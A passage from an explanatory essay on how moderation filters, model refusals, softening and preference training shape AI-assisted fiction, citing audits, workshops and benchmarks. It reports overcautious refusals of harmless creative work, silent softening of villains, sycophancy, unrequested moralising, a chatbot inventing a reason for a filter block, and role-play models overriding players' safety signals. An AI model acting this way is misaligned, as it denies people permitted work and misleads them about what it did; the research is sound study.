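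Dai and colleagues also found changes that OpenAI had not announced. In late August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals of articles on Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 per cent within two weeks. In early September, GPT-5's refusals of articles about abortion rose from zero to 20 per cent, although that was only two articles. The filter itself stayed the same between published versions. If a novelist had used a model all summer for a story about an illegal abortion, it might have started refusing in the autumn without any change in the published rules.

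Some apparent changes may be due to chance. When the researchers sent GPT-4.1 an article on anti-abortion movements 100 times, it refused 75 times, though it had never refused the article in the regular tests. A request close to what the model refuses can succeed one day and fail the next, so a writer can learn fairly little from one refusal about what the model will do.

### Harmless game prompts that current models refused

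Better models have not ended the problem. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari, 2026) tested models on designing interactive stories, in which the reader's choices affect what happens. Its 20 kinds of task include dialogue, characters, puzzles, maps and complete games.

OpenAI's image generator, GPT Image 2, refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused four prompts, two of them for puzzles, because its safety filter classed them as "violative cyber content", and it refused again on several further attempts. Filters meant to stop hacking may react to puzzles because both involve codes, locks and ways of getting in, though the researchers don't establish the cause. Claude Sonnet 5, which scored the results, refused to complete two of its gradings of another model's puzzle, so the researchers had to keep scores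 from an older version.

Some refusals disappeared on a second try, and others disappeared once the prompt stated that the content was fictional. This suggests that missing context causes part of the problem. But a filter that became less strict whenever a prompt contained the word "fictional" would be very easy to fool.

When prompted about a game character's childhood fear of bananas, one model declined to invent details, "since that would just be making things up". The model seems to have applied a rule about honesty to a request for fiction. This failure had nothing to do with safety, so changing a moderation filter would not have helped. Koenitz and colleagues solved it by telling the models that they were narrative designers whose job was to invent.

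The benchmark shows that leading models of 2026 still refused prompts that almost anyone would consider innocent. It doesn't give a rate of false refusals because it scores the quality of what models produce.

### Stories about particular groups

Filters don't make their mistakes evenly. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, compared how often five filters wrongly flagged text about nine groups, including women, LGBT people, disabled people and Christians. Their measure divides the false-positive rate for one group by the rate for the whole dataset:

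$$\text{suppression}_i = \frac{P(\text{flag} \mid \text{acceptable text about group } i)}{P(\text{flag} \mid \text{acceptable text})}$$

If a filter wrongly flags 2 per cent of all acceptable texts but 3 per cent of those about disabled people, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio above 1 means the filter flags acceptable texts about the group more often than acceptable texts overall.

The method needs texts known to be acceptable. Proebsting and colleagues used plot synopses of films and television episodes, as well as existing collections of online comments. They treated a synopsis as acceptable if the work was rated PG-13, TV-14 or lower. This is cautious because a short summary is usually milder than the film itself. They identified works about each group mainly from Wikipedia categories and IMDb tags.

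Text about seven of the nine groups had higher rates of wrongful flags, the exceptions being text about straight people and Christians. The reasons followed stereotypes. Filters flagged text about disability as self-harm, text about LGBT people as sexual, and text about non-Christian religions as hateful. Some of the difference could come from the plots, because films about disability may include more illness and injury than other films with the same rating. Even then, the flags would be wrong, since the synopses were suitable for teenagers. Overall, filters did better on the longer, more creative texts than on online comments.

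For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial filters and found a likely cause of wrongful blocking. The filters often relied on words that name a group, such as "black", to predict hate speech. They wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and replies that argued against hatred, yet missed hatred in coded language. *Watching the Watchers* (2024) points to a common cause in the training data, where hateful text about some groups is overrepresented, so classifiers learn to connect those groups' names with hate.

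A filter that blocks harmless uses of slurs but misses implied bigotry is especially bad for fiction. It may block a gay narrator who jokingly uses a slur about himself, but let through a polite bigot who speaks only in hints. Comedians have made similar complaints about chatbots.

Writers can't easily learn what to expect from filters because the filters disagree. *Model-Dependent Moderation*, by Fasching and Lelkes, compared seven systems and found that the choice of system largely determined what counted as hate speech. The systems agreed more about statements on race, gender and sexual orientation than about statements on class or education, according to the Annenberg School for Communication. One writing tool might therefore allow a snobbish character's speech about the poor while another blocks it. However, the study used short artificial sentences, and a full scene would give the systems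 more context.

### The 2026 complaints about Gemini

In March 2026, users of Google AI Studio, a website for trying out Google's models, noticed that its filter had started erasing whole answers. Previously, it had stopped an answer partway and left the text on the screen. In *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, a thread on Google's forum that had more than 300 replies by November, writers described losing harmless scenes, such as one of a baby eating ice cream, and using up their quotas on text that was then erased.

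Google replied in the same thread that AI Studio is "not a creative writing platform" but a place for developers to test models. It added that the filter seemed to be working as intended and asked for screenshots. Google is entitled to decide what its product is for, but it did not address the complaint about erased text, which would trouble a developer as much as a novelist. A user in *Content blocked bug* wrote that "you cant even see what triggered it".

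One exchange in the thread shows how separate a filter is from the model. The screen read "Content blocked", but when the user asked why, Gemini replied that there were no filters "on my end" and attributed the block to a network fault. The model probably had no information about the filter's decision and produced a plausible guess. A chatbot's explanation of why a scene disappeared is therefore unreliable.

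The complaints are good evidence that the filter's behaviour changed, because many people described the same change, but they don't reliably show how often the filter was wrong. One user noticed that all the screenshots he had looked at were in Russian and wondered whether the filter worked worse in that language. Others were asking for more than harmless fiction. In a later post in the thread, a user objects to interruptions in a sexual roleplay they call "very sensitive and taboo", which Google's rules may well forbid.

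Users made similar complaints about the Gemini app after an update in late August 2026, according to *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), on the anonymous blog The AI Downside. The blog also describes one user's 26 tests, in which Google's filters blocked ordinary character sheets but missed explicit cartoon images. One user's tests prove little, though Hartmann and colleagues found both kinds of error in other filters.

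Researchers at the University of Chicago studied complaints more systematically, using over a thousand Reddit posts about moderation in AI tools. Users generally thought the tools were good at blocking clearly malicious content. Fiction writers objected to blocks on violence in historical and fantasy stories, and identical requests sometimes got different results. One user became so afraid of setting off warnings that they stopped using the tool, an effect that an audit of the filter's output would not detect.

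### Small error rates and long books

A filter can be right nearly all the time and still interrupt most novels. Suppose that a filter wrongly blocks 2 per cent of harmless scenes, and that a novelist writes a harmless book of 60 scenes with its help. If the errors are independent, the chance that every scene gets through is 0.98 multiplied by itself 60 times, or about 30 per cent. The chance of at least one false refusal is therefore

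$$1 - 0.98^{60} \approx 0.70$$

Real errors are not independent. A filter might wrongly block ten scenes in a crime novel and none in a comedy of manners, so fewer than 70 per cent of books would be affected, but some of those would be badly damaged. Redrafting would raise that percentage, since a writer who generates each scene five times gives the filter 300 chances to make a mistake.

Raising the threshold so that the filter flags only scenes with very high scores would block fewer harmless scenes, but it would also let more harmful material through. The invented figures below show this trade-off for a filter that scores 10,000 harmless scenes and 100 harmful ones.

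| Threshold | Harmless scenes blocked | Harmful scenes missed | Chance of a false refusal in a 60-scene novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 500 | 4 | 95% |
| 0.6 | 200 | 10 | 70% |
| 0.8 | 50 | 30 | 26% |

Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 lets through 150 more harmless scenes and 20 more harmful ones. Most adults would probably accept this if the harmful scenes are merely too gory for the product, but nobody should accept it if they sexualise children.

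Separate thresholds for separate categories are therefore sensible. OpenAI's filter appeared to have them in 2023, with a threshold of about 0.24 for sexual content involving minors against 0.62 for violence. (The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because a classifier may give generally lower scores in one category than in another.)

Even at 0.6, the invented filter blocks 200 harmless scenes and only 90 harmful ones, so more than two thirds of its blocks are mistakes. This happens because harmless scenes are so much more common. A developer who looks only at the 90 per cent of harmful scenes caught could believe the filter is working well, even though most of the writers it stops have done nothing wrong.

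Changing a filter's threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, a developer needs a more accurate classifier or more context for it, such as the preceding chapter. Showing a warning instead of blocking the work would also make each mistake much less disruptive for the writer, and the Chicago researchers recommend this where possible. Warnings suit violence in a novel better than material that does harm as soon as it exists.

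### Image filters and nudity

Image filters work in much the same way, but they have even less context to work with. *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (2023) shows how a developer might choose a threshold. It scored 40,904 generated images for sexual content and marked the 95th percentile, the score that only 5 per cent of the images exceed, as a possible threshold.

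A percentile cut-off of this kind blocks about 2,000 of the images, however explicit they are. Even in a collection made up only of landscapes, it would block the ones that scored highest for sexual content. Prompts written to produce violent images rarely got high violence scores, so blocking the top 5 per cent of those images would have caught some fairly mild pictures. A fixed cut-off score based on human judgements of what is unacceptable would be easier to defend.

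Artists also find it hard to tell which rule they have broken. *Gemini Flash 2.5 Image (nano-banana) Safety Filtering Problem*, a post by TKR_Josh on Google's forum, describes a rejected request for a cartoon character firing a gun. Another user suggested that copyright might be the reason. The error message fitted either explanation, so the artist couldn't know whether to change the gun or the character.

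Filters seem to treat sex more strictly than violence in images. *Examining Multimodal Gender and Content Bias in ChatGPT-4o* (2024) found this in an earlier version of ChatGPT and attributed it partly to laws protecting minors and partly to violence being more familiar in media. Violence drew most of the flags in the television audit, but that doesn't necessarily contradict this finding. Popular television has a lot of fighting, and the number of flags depends on the material as well as on how strict the filter is.

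Good measurements of how filters treat artistic nudity are scarce. Mahomed and colleagues found that synopses of episodes with female nudity scored higher for sexual content than those with male nudity, but they had few episodes to compare and scored text rather than images. A life drawing and a pornographic picture may show the same body in the same pose and often differ in purpose, setting or artistic tradition. A person in a gallery can see most of that context, but a filter that receives only the image has to infer it from the style. This might favour a nude that looks like an old oil painting over one that looks like a photograph.

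## Refusals and softened writing by the model itself

Even with every filter switched off, a model can refuse a scene or soften it because of its own training, and a writer often can't tell whether the model or a filter is responsible. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) separated filter blocks from model refusals for several current models. On one difficult set of prompts used to test for needless refusals, a filter blocked 17.4 per cent of those sent to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and the model itself refused another 6.2 per cent, so the filter accounted for nearly three quarters of the total. Leading models now make few mistakes on older tests of this kind, but those tests count only refusals, not softening.

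### How a model learns to refuse or soften

During instruction tuning, developers train the model on dangerous requests, such as for bomb-making instructions, paired with polite refusals. This makes the model more likely to refuse any prompt that resembles those requests. A fictional murderer's monologue can share most of its vocabulary with a real threat, so the model has little basis for learning the difference unless the training examples also include many requests for dark fiction paired with the writing requested.

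Preference training can lead a model to soften a scene without refusing to write it. If raters usually choose the less offensive of two answers, the reward model learns to give offensive text a lower score, and it may do so even when the text is a villain's speech. The main model can then raise its score by making the villain milder. Mirowski and colleagues object that this kind of training does not account for who is writing or for whom.

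The most direct evidence comes from *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, which compares OLMo 3.1 before and after preference training. OLMo 3.1 is an open model whose developer publishes the intermediate stages of its training. Each version played out scenes with three characters, and GPT-4o scored the results.

| Score | Before preference training | After |
|---|---|---|
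| Fidelity to character, mostly moral cast | 15.88 | 16.67 |
| Fidelity to character, mostly immoral cast | 13.44 | 7.01 |
| Quality of the story, mostly moral cast | 32.45 | 46.08 |
| Quality of the story, mostly immoral cast | 26.66 | 39.95 |

Preference training made the stories much better but roughly halved the fidelity of the immoral characters. A reader judging only quality would probably prefer the later version and might not notice that the villain had changed. This result comes from one family of models and one AI judge. Immoral characters may also be harder to write for other reasons, since their profiles contain more conflict and manipulation.

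Models also overreact to dark subjects outside fiction. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), researchers asked models to find themes in interviews with survivors of gun violence. On average the models refused 44 per cent of requests, most often because they judged the survivors' accounts too graphic, although the prompts explained that the work was research. Explicit language and African American English, especially a racial slur that some interviewees used, made refusal almost certain. A novelist whose characters speak this way could expect similar refusals.

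### The comedians' workshops

Professional comedians were among the first writers to describe these problems in detail. Mirowski and colleagues held four workshops with 20 of them, ten in person at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023 and the rest online. Each workshop lasted three hours and paid £300. The comedians spent about 45 minutes alone with a chatbot, trying to write material they would be comfortable performing, though they didn't have to finish it. Those in Edinburgh used ChatGPT, and those online used either ChatGPT or Google's Bard, in versions now long out of date. All of them then filled in questionnaires and talked for an hour in a focus group, first about the exercise and then about AI in comedy generally.

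One questionnaire produced the Creativity Support Index, a score out of 100 for how well a tool supports creative work. It covers exploration, expressiveness, immersion, enjoyment, collaboration with other people, and whether the results were worth the effort. Each comedian rated two statements about each of these from 1 to 10. They also compared the six in pairs, 15 pairs in all, and picked the more important of each, so that what mattered most to them would count most. The index is

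$$\text{CSI} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i\,(a_i + b_i)$$

where *a<sub>i</sub>* and *b<sub>i</sub>* are the two ratings for one of the six and *w<sub>i</sub>* is the number of times the comedian picked it. A tool with full marks would score 20 × 15 / 3, or 100.

The mean score on the index was 54.6, with a standard deviation of 18.1. Mirowski and colleagues call this mediocre, on a scale where 50 is mediocre and 90 is excellent. A comedian who rated every statement 5.5, the midpoint, would have scored 55, so the group was on average very close to neutral. With only 20 people, the true average for comedians like them could plausibly lie between about 46 and 63. Full-time stand-ups gave lower scores than improvisers, actors and dancers. Nobody repeated the exercise with a less restricted model, so it isn't possible to tell from the index how much of the trouble came from refusals.

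The focus groups are more informative. Many of the comedians found the chatbots useful for a quick first draft or the structure of a sketch, but wrote the funny parts themselves. One compared the output to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". The comedians attributed these weaknesses only partly to moderation. They said chatbots also lack life experience to draw on and information about the audience.

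They did blame moderation for several specific failures, mostly with sexually suggestive material, dark humour and offensive jokes. One comedian whose work has dark passages said the chatbot seemed to treat them as a sign of suicidal thoughts and stopped writing anything dark. The chatbot had apparently misread the material, though caution is reasonable when a user may be suicidal.

Another comedian asked for a comic monologue about Asian women and got a statement about respect and inclusion instead. A colleague pointed out that the chatbot had just written a monologue from the perspective of a white man. The two requests differed in more than race, and a model can refuse a prompt once and accept it the next time, so this was not a controlled comparison. Still, later audits of moderation filters found a similar imbalance in much larger samples. The comedians also saw the imbalance in softened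 writing. One said the chatbot removed the gay language from material for a show about who decides what is politically correct.

Several comedians also felt that the chatbot was doing a part of their job that they wanted to keep. They normally start with material that is too harsh or not good enough, then decide what to cut. The chatbot made the cuts before they had seen the material. "A writer is going to moderate themselves", one of them said, and another wanted performers to control the filter settings. Their argument is strong for private drafts, which nobody else has to read, but weaker for a product that sends a model's words straight to the public. Mirowski and colleagues would rather align models with particular communities of comedians and their audiences than with everyone at once.

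All 20 comedians already used AI, so their score of 54.6 may be higher than typical comedians would give. But regular users have also had more chances to run into refusals, so they may be more critical of the tools on that point.

The four researchers all worked at Google DeepMind, part of the company that made Bard, and two of them had performed comedy with AI since 2016. They disclosed their employer, and some comedians asked them which side they were on. The comedians may have been politer to them than to outsiders, but the published complaints are harsh enough that this doesn't seem to have affected the findings much. A bigger worry is that the researchers predicted complaints about stereotypes, blandness, censorship and missing context before the workshops, then asked about these subjects in the focus groups. The workshops are good evidence of the kinds of failure comedians met in 2023,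 but they can't show how common each kind was.

### Five unwanted habits in co-writing

A newer study looked for subtler interference than refusals. Li, Qu and Chang (2026), in *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash for five habits that can steer a writer:

- sycophancy, or excessive praise and agreement
- tone policing, or toning down strong emotion and language
- moralising, or adding a lesson nobody asked for
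- loops, in which the model keeps returning to similar suggestions or refusals
- anchoring, or clinging to earlier ideas and to the conventions of a genre.

They ran 24 chats, one for each combination of four forms (folktale, poem, children's book and novel) and six subjects. Three subjects were dark, such as a serial killer, and three were harmless, such as making breakfast. In each chat they sent a fixed line designed to trigger each habit, varying the order between chats. All three of them then independently marked whether each habit had appeared, and the majority decided. Their agreement appears below as kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree.

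| Habit | What the trigger line did | Chats showing it, out of 24 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Sought praise for brushing teeth with soda | 22 | 0.11 |
| Anchoring | Demanded something completely different | 10 | 0.39 |
| Loops | Complained of being stuck | 8 | 0.37 |
| Moralising | Wanted a hero for whom only lying saves the day | 6 | 0.45 |
| Tone policing | Asked for dialogue in slang | 5 | 0.63 |

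The 92 per cent rate for sycophancy is the most striking and probably the least reliable. The raters barely agreed beyond chance on what counted as excessive, partly because they marked it almost everywhere. The trigger also had nothing to do with writing. Anchoring depended heavily on the form, and appeared in five of the six folktales, where the model repeatedly used familiar conventions.

Moralising appeared in five of the 12 chats about harmless subjects but only one of the 12 about dark ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the model gives brief, cautious replies on dark subjects, which leaves less room for moralising. If so, the brevity may be a kind of softening, but they didn't measure it.

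The study used one model and one chat for each combination, so a few different answers would have changed these rates a lot. The raters had also designed the study. A request for slang is a poor test of tone policing for a writer who wants rage or cruelty, so the figure of five in 24 is weak evidence of how Gemini would have handled an unrepentant murderer as a character.

### Models in the role of a villain

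Tests with villains are much closer to the novelist's problem. Yi and colleagues found that models played characters less faithfully as the characters became less moral. They also ranked 18 models and settings by how well they played villains. GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, came first with a score of 2.96. Claude Opus 4.1 came sixteenth with 2.48, although it was near the top of a public leaderboard for general conversation. Letting models reason before they wrote didn't help. The average villain score was 2.59 without reasoning and 2.57 with it.

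One scene shows what a low score can mean. Two scheming fantasy rulers, Maeve and Erawan, meet outside his tower, and she wants to get in. GLM-4.6 wrote a tense contest of hints and calculated smiles. Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning on, wrote a shouting match in which Maeve insults Erawan and he threatens and shoves her. Claude's version is more violent but less sinister, so a check for violence alone would miss that the model had weakened both villains.

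Yi and colleagues think the models' training in honesty and helpfulness is to blame, because the models lost the most points on the villainous traits of hypocrisy and deceit. Their figures for individual characters fit this explanation fairly well. The models did badly with Kate, the cold manipulator in *East of Eden*, and much better with Francis Begbie, the violent bully in *Trainspotting*. The figures for traits fit less well. Models aren't trained to avoid loyalty, yet they lost more points on average for villains described as loyal (3.74) than for villains described as cruel (3.33).

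Villains in published books might be more complicated than heroes, which could make them harder for models to play. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* tested this by rewriting the same characters with different morals. When moral characters were made immoral, two models' scores fell by about 20 points in scenes with several characters. Making immoral characters moral raised the scores by only 2 to 3 points. A character's morals therefore matter, but the uneven result suggests that the rewriting may also have damaged some profiles.

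Models also tend towards goodness when they make decisions in character. Lai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *RoleCDE*, built a collection of nearly 24,000 dilemmas in which a character's values conflict with conventional morality, and had 17 models choose while in role. Claude Haiku 4.5 took the character's side 13 per cent of the time and GPT-4.1 59 per cent, and only five models did so more than half the time. But many of these characters are ordinary people. In one case, a trade compliance officer must decide whether to report a minor problem that could delay an urgent shipment. Reporting it would fit the role, so some of the apparent failures may be sensible readings of the character.

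Staying in character can also go too far. *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) tested a game antagonist who had to remain menacing but respect any signal that the player wanted to stop or ease off. Another model played the player in 240 conversations with each model tested. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke character in 73 per cent of them. Two open models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B, had the opposite fault and overrode the player's safety signals in 58 and 62 per cent respectively. None of the three reliably met both requirements. The test searched for situations likely to cause failures, so ordinary players would probably see lower rates. Claude's lapses were also concentrated in conversations where players stepped outside the game, when some break in character may be reasonable.

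Some of the lost villainy can be recovered without retraining. A language model gives every possible next word a score, and *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* describes a method that computes these scores twice, once with the character's full profile and once with the immoral traits removed. It then combines them:

$$z_{\text{new}} = z_{\text{full}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{full}} - z_{\text{clean}})$$

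The method favours words that the character's immorality makes more likely. With α set to 1, as in the experiments, a word that scores 2.0 with the full profile and 1.5 with the cleaned one rises to 2.5, while a word that scores 2.0 and 2.6 falls to 1.4. With a small Qwen model, fidelity in scenes with a mostly immoral cast rose from 6.39 to 14.38. The share of those characters' lines that a separate safety model flagged more than doubled, but only from 0.30 to 0.69 per cent. A novelist using an ordinary chatbot can't use this method, because it requires access to the model's internal scores.

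There is a case for some restraint. In *The Rise of Darkness*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model on role-play in which villains spoke between none and half of the dialogue. As the villains' share grew, the model got better at playing characters and worse at multiple-choice questions about offensive and biased content. Wrong answers on such a test are not the same as harm, and a larger model might do better. But the same model may play a murderer for a novelist and answer a teenager's questions about bullying, so its developer has to care whether the role affects its behaviour elsewhere. Tang and colleagues also describe a Joker who advances the plot by explaining in detail how to make a bomb, though a writer can have the character's philosophy and menace without working instructions.

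### When writers found a refusal useful

Writers sometimes benefit from a refusal. *Beyond Compliance* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether refusals could make writers think about how much they relied on AI. In mid-2025, the researchers made GPT-4o refuse harmless requests from 22 creative writers. Each writer brought three requests from work in progress, one each for planning, drafting and revising. They saw normal answers first and then at least 18 refusals. The refusals included an argument that the task was unsuitable for AI and three suggestions for other things to do. Some began with a question about why the writer wanted help, and the tone ranged from inspirational to insulting. The researchers interviewed the writers about their reactions throughout.

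Writers most welcomed refusals that reminded them of something a model couldn't supply. One valued the suggestion to visit different places to see how a character might live. Another, who had been ready to polish whatever the AI produced, decided to look for real experiences first. A third, who had asked for new ideas, chose to think harder about the material they already had. Writers were more willing to reconsider when the task seemed creative to them and the explanation matched their own idea of good writing. They also wanted alternatives with clear benefits, preferably explained step by step.

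When checking grammar or looking up facts, writers generally just wanted an answer. For some who already knew what they wanted to write and needed help putting it into words, a refusal was only an interruption. But one writer thought a refusal at the very beginning, when ideas are least clear, might make them give up. Some writers wanted the model to sound like a plain tool, others wanted it to sound like an encouraging friend, and a few enjoyed the insults as a challenge.

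These results don't support refusing requests for dark fiction. Qin and colleagues used refusals that encouraged writers to do more of the work themselves, but a novelist who is told that her murderer character is unacceptable gets no such encouragement. The writers also knew the refusals were coming and responded to examples over a few hours, and nobody measured whether their writing improved.

Real refusals have often given writers little information. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 144 refusals in which GPT-4o gave no explanation, and 72 per cent of them were the same one-sentence apology. Newer models vary their wording more and tend to give reasons, which at least help a writer decide whether to add context or go elsewhere.

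### What refusals and softening cost a writer

If a model refuses to write the novelist's monologue, she loses a few minutes and perhaps her concentration. But she knows it has refused, so she can explain that the speech is for a novel, try another model or write it herself. The harm is much greater for writers whose subjects repeatedly trigger refusals, as the comedians found, especially if the refusals imply that something is wrong with people like them.

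If the model softens the monologue, she still has a draft, possibly a good one. A writer who wants only a structure to fill in, as many of the comedians did, may lose very little. If she notices the murderer's slight remorse, she can cut it or ask again, although several rounds may take longer than writing the speech from scratch. If she misses it, it stays in the book, and a little remorse in each of ten scenes could leave the murderer halfway to redemption by the last chapter, though she never decided to redeem him.

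An experienced novelist will probably notice most of this softening, but a beginner may not, and may even conclude that such scenes should sound that mild. For work that depends on cruelty or menace, softening is therefore likely to do more damage than an occasional refusal.

Softened writing is much harder to measure than refusals, which are themselves difficult to count automatically. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, a search for typical refusal phrases put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8 per cent, but judges who considered the whole answer put it at 20.9 per cent, because the model often opened with a refusal and then answered anyway. For Claude Opus 5, the search found 7.0 per cent and the judges 11.5 per cent, because that model declined in a more conversational way. A softened scene contains no telltale phrase to search for, so someone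 has to compare what the writer wanted with what the model wrote.

The novelist can do some of this herself by listing what the scene must keep, such as the lack of remorse, and checking each draft against the list. The model could also help by adding a sentence to say that it had held back, as Anthropic wants Claude to do. She would then have the same choices as after a refusal, and a draft to work from.

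## Why preference training makes prose and poetry more alike

A model can also be dull without refusing or softening anything. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) prints three short stories that a model wrote when asked to begin with "Without a goodbye". In all three, a woman named Elara vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. No safety rule requires this, and many other plots would be just as harmless.

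Safety training probably has little to do with this kind of sameness. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found something similar when they asked models for a random whole number from 0 to 10. One tuned version of Llama 3.1 answered 7 most of the time. (Tuned models have had instruction tuning and usually preference training as well.) The base model also favoured 7, but much less strongly. Since 7 is no safer than 4, the cause must lie elsewhere in the training, and the mathematics of preference training suggests a possible cause.

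### The training objective

Preference training balances a high score from the reward model against closeness to the model that the training started from. For a prompt *x*, the developer looks for the model π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

*y* is a possible response, π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the new model gives it, and π<sub>0</sub>(*y*|*x*) is its probability under the starting model. The reward model's score for the response is *r*(*x*,*y*), so the first term is the average score. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new model's probabilities differ from the starting model's. It is the average of log(π/π<sub>0</sub>) over the new model's responses, and it is zero if the probabilities are the same. The positive number β sets the size of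 the penalty for this difference.

The best possible model under this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side needs rescaling so the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula in a few lines, treating the probability of each response as a separate unknown. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one response to another gains nothing, so *r* − β log(π/π<sub>0</sub>) must have the same value for every response. Solving for π gives the formula.

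If one response scores a point higher than another, training with β at 1 multiplies its probability relative to the other by about 2.7. With β at 0.5 the factor is about 7.4, and as β approaches zero the top-scoring response takes nearly all the probability. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure towards a single answer comes from maximising average reward, and that the penalty only opposes it. A model that writes one excellent story a thousand times earns the same average score as a model that writes a thousand different, equally high-scoring stories.

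The formula also keeps responses with equal scores in their original proportions. If the scores reflected only quality, the model's choices among equally good endings would therefore stay as varied as they were before training.

### Raters' liking for familiar text

Scores reflect more than quality, because people tend to like what they have met before and can read easily. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting tilt in ratings typicality bias. They estimate how familiar a text is from its probability under a base model, which has learned from an enormous amount of writing, and split the reward into two parts:

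$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$$

The first part, *q*, is the response's real quality, and α is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term that depends only on the prompt, which makes no difference to the result.) Putting this reward into the solution above adds a factor of exp(α log π<sub>0</sub>/β), which is the same as π<sub>0</sub> to the power α/β. Combined with the π<sub>0</sub> already in the formula, it gives

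$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{q(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

When several responses are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so it cancels. Training then raises each starting probability to the power 1 + α/β and rescales the results.

Suppose the novelist asks for the last lines of the murderer's monologue without specifying his mood, and three endings would be equally good. If α equals β, the power is 2.

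| Ending | Probability before | Squared | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remorse | 50% | 0.25 | 66% |
| Defiance | 30% | 0.09 | 24% |
| Indifference | 20% | 0.04 | 11% |

The squares add up to 0.38, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. Two writers who made the same request would have a 38 per cent chance of getting the same ending before training and a 50 per cent chance afterwards. If α were three times β, the power would be 4 and the ending would be remorse 87 per cent of the time. Rare endings lose the largest share of their probability. When the power is 2, an ending that was 50 times less likely than the favourite becomes 2,500 times less likely.

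A model can therefore give a murderer remorse without any safety training, if remorse is the most common ending in the text it learned from. If the novelist rules out remorse in her prompt, the quality term should favour endings that follow her prompt, but she can't rule out every cliché in advance.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings of model answers. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that raters had judged equally correct, the more typical answer still tended to be rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another, each with an uncertainty of 0.07. This is good evidence of a bias in that dataset but weaker evidence about fiction, because typical answers may also be clearer, which is a fair reason to find them helpful. The estimates also can't be used directly in the exponent, because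 they use the average probability per token while the formula uses the probability of the whole response.

Some evidence comes from stories. According to *Narrative Flattening* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced the names, settings and professions that recur in model fiction to preference data rather than to the text used in earlier training. If they are right, the name Elara is probably common in model fiction because of raters' choices.

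Reward models can also reduce variety by themselves. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 people rate each of 750 responses to open-ended requests. Reward models' scores matched the average human rating less well when responses were of similar quality or when the raters disagreed. Training makes higher-scoring responses more probable, so a reward model that gives equally good responses different scores will reduce variety even if the raters had no bias.

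### Original poems and pleasant poems

West and Potts compared three versions of the language model Llama 3.1 70B: the base model and two tuned versions, Llama-Instruct and Tulu. Each version wrote four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. For each subject, the researchers used five poems from each version in three separate contests, for originality, pleasantness and overall preference. People recruited online compared random pairs of poems, 60 pairs per contest and 720 in all, and the researchers used their choices to produce a ranking.

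| Model | Wins for originality | Wins for pleasantness | Wins for preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-Instruct | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tulu | 0 | 2 | 2 |

One of the base model's coffee poems opens with "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine", while one of Tulu's opens with "Rich aroma fills the air". People tended to prefer the more pleasant poems (rank correlation 0.34), but their preferences had almost no relation to originality (−0.08). A reward model trained on choices like these might learn to favour pleasantness, but not originality.

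The experiment was small, with 20 poems from each model and about eight comparisons per poem in each contest. The originality result is still hard to attribute to chance. If the three models were equally original, the base model would win all four contests only about once in 81 tries. If they were equally pleasant, it would win none of the four pleasantness contests about one time in five, so that result is much weaker evidence.

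A model can also win a contest with one good poem, however bad its others are. The base model's poems had the worst median rank for preference, 10.5 out of 15. A poet who wants one strange line and doesn't mind throwing away the rest might still choose the base model, but most people who want a verse for a birthday card would not. Four-line poems by models from 2024 are weak evidence about longer work by current models.

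### How predictable models are beside professional writers

*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* looks for the same narrowing in fiction. Its basic measure is surprisal. If a model gives the next token a probability *p*, the surprisal is −log *p*, so an unlikely word has high surprisal. The study gave open models the beginning of a story and compared the author's next sentence with a model's continuation of the same length, then repeated this through the rest of the story. The texts were short stories that *The New Yorker* published between 2010 and 2019, and 230 stories that skilled writers wrote in workshops.

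The authors' sentences had two to four times the surprisal of the models' own, but most of that gap came from the scoring method. Each model scored its own writing, which naturally has low surprisal for the model that produced it. When Llama 3.1 8B scored the work of four other models, the surprisal of the authors' sentences was only 2 to 16 per cent higher.

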